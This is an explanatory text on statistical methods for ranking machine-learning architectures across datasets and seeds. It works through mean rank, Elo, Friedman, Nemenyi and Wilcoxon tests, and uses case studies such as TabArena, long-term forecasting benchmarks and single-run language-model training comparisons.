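B beats A on one of the three datasets and C beats A on all three, so A's mean rank is 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.33. A and C each beat B on two of the three, so B's mean rank is 1 + 2/3 + 2/3, which is also 2.33. They tie because A's worse record against C cancels out its lead over B. Removing C lowers A's mean rank by 1 and B's by only 0.67, which puts A ahead.

With *m* architectures and a mean rank of *R*, the pairwise win rate averaged over all opponents equals (*m* − *R*)/(*m* − 1), so it always gives the same order as the mean rank.

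Elo ratings come from chess. They give each competitor a number chosen so that differences predict results:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. The model assumes that one number per architecture explains its results against every opponent. For the invented table, it predicts that A and B are evenly matched and that each beats C on one dataset in six, but A actually beat B on two datasets in three and never beat C. When every architecture meets every other on every dataset, ratings fitted by maximum likelihood rank the architectures in the same order as their win rates.

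*LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting models, reports mean rank, win rate and Elo for twelve models. All three summarize the same wins and losses, so their agreement is not additional evidence for a ranking. When one model never loses, maximum likelihood would make its Elo rating infinite, so any finite rating depends on the fitting procedure. On data recorded every six minutes, for example, one model beat all its rivals on two error measures and got ratings of 1780 and 1783.

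### The Friedman test and the objection to it

The Friedman test checks whether the mean ranks of several methods differ by more than chance. It ranks the *k* methods on each of *N* datasets, averages the ranks, and calculates

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

If all the methods are equally good, every mean rank should be near (*k* + 1)/2 and the statistic should be small. For A, B and C, the statistic is 2.0, with an exact *p*-value of 0.53. With three methods and three datasets, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.028, which occurs only when the methods rank in the same order on every dataset.

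If the test finds a difference, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. It declares two methods different when their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The constant *q* grows with the number of methods to allow for the extra comparisons. Demšar's example compares four versions of the decision tree program C4.5 on 14 datasets. The default version had a mean rank of 3.14. Tuning one setting gave 2.00, tuning another gave 2.89, and tuning both gave 1.96. The Friedman statistic was 9.28, which is significant at the 5% level. But the critical difference was 1.25 and the largest gap was only 1.18, so the Nemenyi test did not identify which versions differed. A plan to compare the tuned versions only with the default would have required three comparisons instead of six. That would have lowered the critical difference to 1.16, small enough to show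 that tuning both settings helped.

The Friedman test also needs a result for every method on every dataset. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic time series, had to drop two methods from its main test because one had no results on two datasets and the other had none on three.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the result of such a test for two methods depends on which other methods are included. They construct a case with 20 datasets in which A and B have the same average and each wins on ten. Any sensible test of the two gives a *p*-value of 1. They then add three more methods, which fall between A and B on the first ten datasets but mostly beat both on the rest. The mean ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference between A and B becomes significant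 under the mean-ranks test.

This can happen without any intent to mislead. Suppose a paper compares an older method with a new one and three weaker variants of the new one, and the old and new methods each win on half the datasets. The old method comes last of five on the datasets where the new one wins, because the variants beat it too. The new method comes second on the rest. Its mean rank is 1.5 and the old method's is 3, although each beats the other equally often.

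Adding methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two others. In a simulation with 20 datasets, Benavoli and colleagues gave B a true advantage over A of 1.5 standard deviations. A test that counts wins detected it 94% of the time. After they added three methods that were far better than both, the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time. The gap between the ranks of A and B had not changed, but the gap the test requires grows with the number of methods.

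The same thing happens with real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets, including naive Bayes and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes. The other five classifiers form ten possible pairs. The difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes was significant when they were compared alongside seven of those pairs, but not alongside the other three.

Their remedy is to test each pair of methods separately with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the gaps between the two methods on the datasets by absolute size, starting at 1 for the smallest, and compares the sum of the ranks for one method's wins with the sum for the other's. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the *p*-value is 0.0002 regardless of which other methods are in the comparison. The test assumes that the gaps are distributed symmetrically. If that is doubtful, one can use the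 sign test, which only counts wins but needs more datasets to detect a difference.

The signed-rank test gives a tie between A and B. B's three-point win has rank 3, and A's two one-point wins share ranks 1 and 2, so each architecture's ranks sum to 3. Of the rules tried so far on these two architectures alone, one favours B, several favour A and one gives a tie.

Pairwise tests still need a correction for the number of pairs. Holm's method, which Demšar describes, compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first comparison that is not significant. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) covers more powerful corrections for comparing all pairs. In Demšar's example, the signed-rank test between the default version and the one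 ranked 2.00 gives a *p*-value of about 0.009, just above the threshold of 0.0083 for six pairs. Pairwise tests therefore remove the influence of other methods but cannot make up for having few datasets.

The number of datasets also limits what these tests can detect. As with paired seeds, a method that wins on every dataset needs at least six datasets to reach the 5% level against a single rival. Comparing six architectures with each other takes 15 tests, and a Bonferroni correction for these raises the minimum to ten datasets.

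### TabArena: one set of results, two winners

TabArena is a public leaderboard for methods that use tables of data to predict an outcome, such as whether a bank customer will leave. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They dropped duplicates, artificial data, tables with fewer than 500 training examples, and data that need a split by time or group. Each small dataset has 30 train-test splits, and each larger one has nine. They averaged each dataset's error over its splits so that every dataset counts once.

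The first version covers 16 models, most of them in default, tuned, and tuned and ensembled forms, for a total of 44 entries. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models. The next table shows five of the tuned and ensembled entries.

| Model | Elo | Mean rank | Normalised score | Harmonic mean rank | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | **1569** | **8.5** | **0.537** | 4.9 | 1 |
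| TabM | 1552 | 9.2 | 0.502 | 4.4 | 4 |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 9.9 | 0.452 | 5.5 | 2 |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 11.6 | 0.433 | 7.3 | 0 |
| TabPFNv2 | 1414 | 14.9 | 0.476 | **3.1** | **11** |

RealMLP, a neural network, comes first by three of these measures. It also leads on improvability, which is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets. TabPFNv2, a network trained in advance on many other tables, is eleventh by Elo and mean rank, but it has the most wins and the best harmonic mean rank. The harmonic mean favors methods that sometimes rank at or near the top, even if they rank poorly on other datasets. For example, a method that ranks first on one dataset and twentieth on another has a harmonic mean rank of 1.9, while a method that ranks eighth on both has 8.

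The normalised score here gives the best entry 1 and the median entry 0, and raises negative scores to 0. Very bad entries therefore can't push the good entries' scores close together, as the useless architecture did in the invented table. But the score also ignores all differences between entries below the median.

TabPFNv2 ranks low by Elo and mean rank largely because of how the leaderboard fills in missing results. The model accepts at most 10,000 training examples and 500 features, so it could run on only 33 of the 51 datasets. For the other 18, Erickson and colleagues used the results of a default random forest, which has a mean rank of 33.1 over the whole benchmark. If the forest's mean rank is about the same on those 18 datasets, TabPFNv2's mean rank on the 33 where it ran must have been about 5. On a separate leaderboard for those 33 datasets, TabPFNv2 ranks first by a wide margin.

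Both leaderboards are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on the tables a user has. Someone who needs one method for tables of every size should count TabPFNv2's limits against it, but someone with 2,000 rows has no reason to.

The top places on the full leaderboard are also uncertain. RealMLP leads TabM by 17 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win on 52% of datasets, and the 95% intervals of their ratings overlap. Erickson and colleagues ran Friedman and Nemenyi tests and always found a group of top models that they could not separate, which included at least one neural network and one boosted-tree method. Intervals for such ratings should be calculated by resampling whole datasets, because the 946 pairwise comparisons that one dataset produces among 44 entries are far from independent.

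*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) analyses TabArena's 30 binary classification, eight multiclass and 13 regression tasks separately instead of using the pooled ratings. This avoids pooling three different error measures, but it leaves only eight datasets for comparing many methods on multiclass tasks.

### Forecasting without a champion

Researchers still commonly judge long-term forecasting architectures by their average error on a fixed set of datasets, according to *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026). In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tested what conclusions such averages can support. They tuned five leading architectures on each of 14 datasets with 40 trials, then trained models with the chosen settings using three seeds.

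iTransformer had the lowest mean squared error averaged across datasets, 0.570 against 0.712 for the runner-up, TimeXer, but nearly all of this lead came from one dataset, MotorImagery. Errors there are several times larger than elsewhere, and iTransformer had less than half the error of any rival. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks from 0.142 to 0.003. The average was even less useful for judging TimeMixer, whose training failed to converge on one dataset, leaving it with a mean error of 2,408 despite an ordinary mean rank of 3.00.

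The five architectures' mean ranks ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, with iTransformer, PatchTST and TimeXer tied for first. The pairwise results among these three form a cycle, which no rating with one number per architecture can represent. PatchTST beat iTransformer on eight of the 14 datasets, iTransformer beat TimeXer on eight, and TimeXer beat PatchTST on eight.

Brigato and colleagues then added a sixth architecture, iPatch, which they built by modifying iTransformer. It beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, which increased iTransformer's mean rank by 11/14, from 2.93 to 3.71. TimeXer lost to iPatch on only seven datasets, so its mean rank increased only to 3.43. Adding iPatch moved iTransformer from joint first to joint last, although none of iTransformer's own scores had changed.

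iPatch had the best mean rank of the six, at 3.07, but the Friedman test gave a *p*-value of 0.95, so the data provide no evidence that any of them is better in general. Brigato and colleagues do claim that iPatch beats iTransformer, based on a sign test with a *p*-value of 0.05. This claim is weak. The exact two-sided *p*-value for 11 wins out of 14 is 0.057, and a Bonferroni correction for the 15 possible pairs would require about 0.003.

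The choice of forecast horizons (how far ahead the models predict) can also change which model has the best average. On six of the datasets, Brigato and colleagues left out one of the four usual horizons at a time. TimeXer had the lowest average error when they dropped either of the two shortest horizons, DLinear when they dropped the second longest, and iTransformer when they dropped the longest.

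The tests assume that datasets are independent, but some are related. Four of the 14 datasets are recordings of two electricity transformers, each at two sampling rates. Erickson and colleagues removed variants of this kind from TabArena. In the original iTransformer paper, averaging over these four datasets and over the horizons raised the method's share of first places from 33% to 71%. Merging related datasets is sensible, but researchers should decide whether to do so before they see the results.

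A later version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models on the same number of datasets and reaches the same conclusion. Pooled results also don't show why one model beats another. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* argues that comparisons treat important design differences as implementation details, which leads to inconsistent results.

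### When different architectures win on different data

Even an accurate average can be a poor guide to a particular dataset. In the invented table, C leads B by 2.7 points on average, but after subtracting the seed variance, the lead has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between datasets. If leads are normally distributed, B would beat C on about one new dataset in four. Three datasets give only a rough estimate of this share, but a paper with 30 datasets could usefully report it alongside the average.

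Before concluding that the best architecture depends on the data, one should check that the gap between architectures changes by more than would be expected from seed variation. C's lead over B is nine points larger on dataset 2 than on dataset 1, and the standard error of that change is 1.4, so the change is almost certainly real. B's lead over A changes by four points between the same datasets, with a standard error of 3.0. This reverses the order of A and B, but with more runs the order could easily be the same on both datasets.

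A plot with one row per dataset, giving the gap between two architectures and its interval, shows such differences most clearly. Sorting the rows by a property such as training set size makes a pattern easy to see. A matrix of pairwise wins shows circles like the one among the forecasting models. Adding a competitor leaves the matrix's existing entries the same, though it can change the mean ranks.

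Patterns found in this way need testing on new datasets. Two earlier forecasting benchmarks advised using transformers on data with clear patterns and linear models on data without them. Brigato and colleagues compared DLinear, a linear model, with PatchTST, a transformer, on one dataset of each kind, and PatchTST won on both. Two datasets can't refute the advice, but the result shows that such rules may rest on little evidence. The limit on TabPFNv2 is a safer basis for separate leaderboards, because it was known before anyone saw the scores.

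Winning on a single dataset is weak evidence that a model is especially suited to it. Erickson and colleagues offer a smaller version of their benchmark, TabArena, with one split per dataset, and consider a new model worth publishing if it beats the others on at least one dataset. They have good reason to value specialists, because an ensemble of all the models on TabArena outperformed every individual model. But if a new model and its 16 rivals were all equally good, the new model would still come first on at least one of 51 datasets about 95% of the time. Repeating the comparison with new splits and seeds would show whether the model is really better on the dataset it won.

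## Comparing architectures that were each trained only once

Training a large language model costs so much that many papers train each architecture once and report one score for each. The table of results then has one row per run and also one row per architecture, so the two rankings coincide. The order is correct for the trained models, apart from the error due to a limited test set. For the architectures it also depends on luck. Each score is the sum of the architecture's average *μ* and the deviation *ε* of that particular run, so the gap between two scores is

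$$s_B - s_A = (\mu_B - \mu_A) + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

If two architectures were each trained only once, a three-point gap between their scores could come entirely from the difference between the architectures or entirely from variation between training runs, and a researcher can't tell which from the two scores alone. Estimating the variance between runs requires at least two runs of the same architecture.

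On dataset 1 of the invented table, there are 125 possible ways to draw one run per architecture. B wins in 74 of them, A in 25 and C in 12, and the remaining 14 end in a tie for first place.

Even a wide lead doesn't reliably identify the architecture with the best average here. The winner leads by four points or more in 46 of the draws, and A wins 25 of those despite having the lowest average of the three. In all 25, the run drawn for A is its only one that scored 92.

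### The smallest gap that two single runs can establish

If both architectures have a seed variance of *σ*² and the runs are independent, the gap between two single runs has a variance of 2*σ*². For equally good architectures with normally distributed scores, the gap stays within 1.96 standard deviations of zero 95% of the time. The smallest gap worth reading as a difference is therefore

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

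In practice, researchers usually estimate *σ* from a few repeated runs. The multiplier for this estimate, *s*, has to come from the *t* distribution, which allows for the error in *s*. With five runs, the multiplier is 2.776 instead of 1.96, and the threshold rises to 3.93*s*. Chanin derived both thresholds in the audit of sparse autoencoders, where *s* measures only evaluation noise, so they apply to comparisons between two particular trained autoencoders. To compare architectures, *s* has to come from retraining.

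The next table gives the multiplier of *s* for different numbers of repeated runs. The last column applies when the repeated runs are of the baseline and their average is compared with a single run of a new architecture. With *n* baseline runs, the gap has a variance of *σ*²(1 + 1/*n*).

| Repeated runs | Two single runs | One new run against the baseline's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.97 | 15.56 |
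| 3 | 6.08 | 4.97 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 3.56 |
| 5 | 3.93 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 2.37 |
| *σ* known | 2.77 | 1.96 |

Two repeats are almost useless for this purpose, and most of the improvement comes by the fifth. With *S* runs of each architecture, the threshold becomes $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where *t* has 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom. Chanin puts the threshold at roughly 1.6*s* for three runs and 1.0*s* for five, but the formula gives 2.27*s* and 1.46*s*.

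On dataset 1, B and C each have a standard deviation of 1.58, so a threshold based on five runs is 6.2 points. The largest gap between a listed run of B and one of C is 6 points, so comparing one run of each could not establish that B is better, even though B's average is two points higher.

Single runs can reliably establish only very large differences. With *n* = 1, the sample-size formula for planning runs gives a required true gap of 3.96*σ* for an 80% chance of passing the 2.77*σ* threshold. An architecture with that advantage would win 99.7% of single-run comparisons.

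The threshold also assumes that the researcher chose the two architectures before seeing the scores. If ten equally good architectures have one run each, the highest and lowest scores differ by 3.1*σ* on average. A researcher who picks that pair after seeing the scores needs a threshold of about 4.5*σ*.

### Where to borrow an estimate of the noise

The best way to estimate *s* is from repeated runs of one baseline architecture, with the same data, training length and score as the main comparison. This still assumes that the new architecture varies as much as the baseline. B's five runs average 86, and the table's multiplier of 3.04 gives a range of 81.2 to 90.8 for a further run of B. A's run at 92 is outside this range. It is correct to conclude that A's runs are not distributed like B's, but the difference is mostly that A's runs are more spread out. Using each architecture's own variance,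 the threshold for a gap between single runs would be $1.96\sqrt{30 + 2.5}$, or 11.2 points, and no pair of runs in the table differs by that much.

Training a smaller model repeatedly takes less compute. By the usual estimate, which multiplies weights by training tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), a model with 551 million weights trained on 11 billion tokens needs about 17 times the compute of one with 134 million weights trained on 2.7 billion tokens. But the smaller model's results may vary less between training runs than the larger model's.

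van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the way the training program grouped the text into batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks was largely consistent across seeds, and the models went through similar phases of learning at about the same training steps. The runs were less alike in their individual answers. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on the two tasks examined most closely, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

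Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy. Both were at the largest size, and they were the only runs in which the loss spiked during training. Estimating noise from the four smaller sizes would not have revealed this risk, yet someone who trained the largest model once would have had a one in five chance of getting such a run. Even with a single run, a researcher can check the training log for a spike.

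A noise estimate also has to come from the same score it is used to judge. Chanin reports that evaluation noise on one metric differed by up to about a factor of two between four autoencoders. That difference could be chance, because two standard deviations from five runs each can differ threefold by chance. But the detailed results include much larger differences, such as standard deviations of 0.007 for one autoencoder and 0.060 for another when the SCR test switched off 500 features.

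### A borrowed estimate at work

Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, introduced a method for training one language model on many machines with slow connections between them. Each machine trains its own copy of the model, called a replica, and sends a small selection of its weights to some of the others. An earlier method, GASLoC, sends the whole model to one or two others. The study compares training methods rather than architectures, but the statistical problem is the same. It used one seed per configuration and reported these losses for the model with 134 million weights, where lower is better:

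| Replicas | SPICE | GASLoC, two recipients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 3.19 | 3.21 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 3.20 | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 3.21 | 3.31 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 3.23 | 3.37 | 0.14 |

To gauge the noise, Cagnasso and colleagues cite the GASLoC study, which trained models of this size with 16 replicas and four seeds. The standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.011. Treating this as the true value gives a threshold of 0.030, and treating it as an estimate from four runs gives 0.050. The gaps for 64 and 128 replicas exceed both thresholds, the gap for 32 replicas exceeds only the lower one, and the two smallest gaps exceed neither. Because 0.011 is the largest of several estimates, the higher threshold is probably too strict.

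The borrowed standard deviation may not hold for 128 replicas, where runs could vary more. But the standard deviation there would have to be more than four times as large to put the largest gap at the 2.77*σ* threshold. The gap also grows at every step of the table, which would be unlikely if it were all noise. So there is good evidence that SPICE is better with many replicas, but little evidence of a difference with few.

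Borrowing a standard deviation from an unrelated study is riskier because the values vary between studies. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0036 in Sengupta's small language models, 0.0082 in the 300-million-weight model from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, and 0.011 in GASLoC. These give thresholds of 0.010, 0.023 and 0.030, so a gap of 0.02 would count as real under the first threshold but as noise under the other two.

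### How much benchmark scores vary

Architecture researchers outside the largest companies often train models with about 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much benchmark scores at this scale change with the seed. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by up to 3 on yes-or-no questions, and by 1 to 3 on other tests of this kind. They varied more on tasks in which the model writes its answer, by 9 and 8 points on two tests of finding facts in documents. The variation was similar when only the initial weights changed and the order of the training data stayed fixed. If each architecture was trained only once, a 2-point gain on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

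Allen-Zhu counts only differences larger than these swings as meaningful. Whether this threshold is strict enough depends on the number of seeds, because the range of scores grows with the number of runs. The range of eight normally distributed scores averages 2.85*σ*, close to the threshold for a single pair. The range of three averages only 1.7*σ*, so using it as the threshold would count many chance differences as meaningful.

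These swings are compatible with the stability in PolyPythias, whose largest model has 29 times as many weights as its smallest. On tasks that the models could do, the gaps between sizes were wide enough to persist when the seed changed. Competing architectures of the same size usually have much closer scores.

Some of the differences Allen-Zhu found between architectures were larger than the noise. Transformers were better than linear models at finding facts in a text, even a short one. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, while a linear model compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size. Allen-Zhu reported the best of two learning rates for the transformers and the best of three for the linear models. This gave the linear models slightly more chances of a lucky run, so it can't explain the transformers' lead. Several other designs were too close to rank.

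Allen-Zhu's remedy is to compare architectures on synthetic tasks, where the gaps between them can be larger. In one task, the model receives the links of a chain in random order and must name the item *k* steps after a given one. Transformers could follow eight steps in one version and 16 in another, while linear models could follow four in both. A program can generate unlimited training examples with a controlled mixture of difficulties, so even small models learn the skill. Allen-Zhu avoided testing models on inputs longer than those they were trained on, because those results are sensitive to the seed.

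The argument is weakest in extending results from synthetic tasks to ordinary text. Removing one component from a linear model called Gated DeltaNet ruined its performance on two of the synthetic skills but hardly affected the 1.3-billion-weight models trained on real text. Allen-Zhu takes this as a sign that training at that scale is too limited to reveal the difference, but it could also mean that the component matters little for real text. Preliminary results from models with up to 8 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens agree with several of the synthetic findings. This supports Allen-Zhu's interpretation in general but does not settle whether this component matters for real text.

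Fine-tuning can be noisy too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The estimated sampling error from the limited number of test questions was ±3.4 points, and the variation from training was roughly twice that. An error bar that covers only the test questions would therefore leave out the larger source of error. In the low-scoring run, the model omitted the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its logic score was about 20 points lower.

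Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the scores were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 2.3 to 28 points. Two scores near 76 and one near 69 may also mean that training occasionally fails in a particular way, in which case a single standard deviation describes the risk poorly.

### Whether to spend the compute on tuning instead

Cagnasso and colleagues defend their single runs by saying that they prefer to use their compute for tuning hyperparameters. This argument has some force, since Omi and colleagues found that hyperparameters usually affect scores more than seeds do. Cagnasso and colleagues also point out that other studies of language-model training report single seeds, but that is not evidence that single runs are reliable.

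The choice is less stark for small models. For the model with 134 million weights, Cagnasso and colleagues searched six values of one learning rate, three of another and three of a momentum setting, or up to 54 combinations for each configuration. Repeating one chosen setting four more times would add about 7% to the compute for such a search and give a noise estimate for the study's own setup. For the model with 7 billion weights, they fixed the learning rate after short preliminary runs, so the compute saved by not repeating runs did not go into a thorough search either. At that size, the compute needed for each run is a better justification for training only once.

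A search with one seed per setting also favors lucky runs. If ten settings are equally good and have independent noise, the best of their ten scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. With a standard deviation of 0.011, its loss is about 0.017 lower. Cagnasso and colleagues chose settings on one set of text and measured the final loss on another, which removes luck specific to the first set but not luck that makes a run better on all text. An advantage of 0.017 could explain SPICE's lead with 16 replicas but not with 128.

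Skipping the noise estimate can waste more compute than it saves. The researchers training the Greek models spent several weeks treating disappointing accuracy as a problem with their training data, and built five more datasets to fix it, before they repeated a run. The differences they were interpreting were all smaller than the 7.7-point gap between their best and worst seeds. They calculated that establishing the largest of these effects would have taken about 11 seeds per version, which was more than they could run. Three runs at the start would have shown that accuracy was too noisy for the comparisons they had planned.

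### Getting more from a few extra runs

Suppose a baseline and a new architecture have each been trained once, and there is enough compute for four more runs. Splitting the runs equally is better for this single comparison. Using all four on the baseline gives a threshold of 3.04*s*, while three runs of each architecture lower it to 2.27*s* and give an early indication of whether the new architecture's scores vary more. With ten new architectures, four extra runs can't cover them all, but five runs of the baseline provide a noise estimate for every comparison. A researcher can then repeat the promising candidates, ideally scoring them on the new runs alone.

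Pairing the seeds lowers the threshold for one pair from 2.77*σ* to $2.77\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$, where *r* is the correlation between the scores of paired runs. Because *r* can't be estimated from one pair, this helps only if there are several pairs, even if they come from a smaller model.

*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps to force groups of rows in a weight matrix to be at right angles to one another. It combines matched runs, averages over seeds and three model sizes. Because such methods also fix the length of each row, the paper compares them with a control called sphere optimization, in which each row has a direction of fixed length and a separate learned size, with no constraint between rows. The next table gives changes in loss in thousandths, where negative values are improvements.

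| Comparison | 360 million weights | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere optimization against Muon, a standard training algorithm | −13 | −13 | −12 |
| Right angles within groups of 32 rows, against sphere optimization | +5.2 | +1.9 | +0.8 |

The gain from sphere optimization hardly changes with model size. The harm from the right-angle constraint almost disappears in larger models, so a study of the smallest model alone would have exaggerated it. One variant of the constraint helped the smallest model slightly, but this gain also faded as the models grew.

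Even careful repetition can't correct an unfair baseline. Hu and colleagues re-examined a method called POET. Its released code compared POET with a baseline trained using the common algorithm AdamW, and stored the baseline's weights at low numerical precision. Higher precision improved the AdamW results by 80 to 150 thousandths. POET's lead in short runs shrank from 31 thousandths to 9, and it fell behind when training continued longer.

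Single runs at different model sizes and on different training data can serve as repetitions if the claim is about the average effect. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models benefit from a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences. Their main experiment compared models with and without the warm-up at three sizes and on four mixtures of training text. Nearly all of these 12 comparisons rest on one run per version. At 3 billion weights, one main training run took about 1,136 GPU hours, and they repeated only two configurations, with three seeds each.

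The warm-up raised the average score on ten benchmarks in ten of the 12 comparisons, made no difference in one and lowered it in one. A sign test on the 11 that changed gives a *p*-value of about 0.01, so the average benefit is fairly convincing. The score on BLiMP, the grammar test, rose in nine of the 12 (*p* = 0.15). On one mixture of text, it changed by +0.3 points at 500 million weights, +1.6 at 1 billion and −0.3 at 3 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore had good reason to doubt the earlier theory that the warm-up works by teaching grammar.

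Each cell of such a grid is still as uncertain as any other single comparison. The two cases without a benefit used the same mixture of text, and Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for a cause in its composition but found none. Without repeat runs, chance remains a possible explanation. The study also called a gain stable if its average over later checkpoints exceeded its standard deviation between them. Like the 30 checkpoints of the Three-Phase Transformer, this criterion captures fluctuation within one pair of runs but not variation between seeds.

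**Choosing a less noisy score.** Adding test tasks can make a score steadier without training more autoencoders. SAEBench's original probing test uses five datasets. Its newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes its classifiers more carefully. With one feature per task, these changes reduced the smallest gap between two trained autoencoders that can be distinguished from evaluation noise from 0.035 to 0.004. Neither threshold accounts for variation between training runs.

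When one score is too noisy to compare models, another may show an effect large enough to see in a single training run. In the Greek study, accuracy was too noisy to compare training recipes, but fine-tuning clearly changed the language in which the models reasoned. The original models reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases. After fine-tuning, the released models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, and all three runs in the seed test reasoned in Greek.

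A score that varies little between seeds may still be the wrong one for comparing architectures. A language model's loss is usually stable in this way, but Allen-Zhu warns that some linear models reach a low loss early by memorising quickly and then do badly at complex reasoning. A researcher who cares about reasoning can use the loss to check that training went normally, but needs enough runs to compare the architectures on reasoning.
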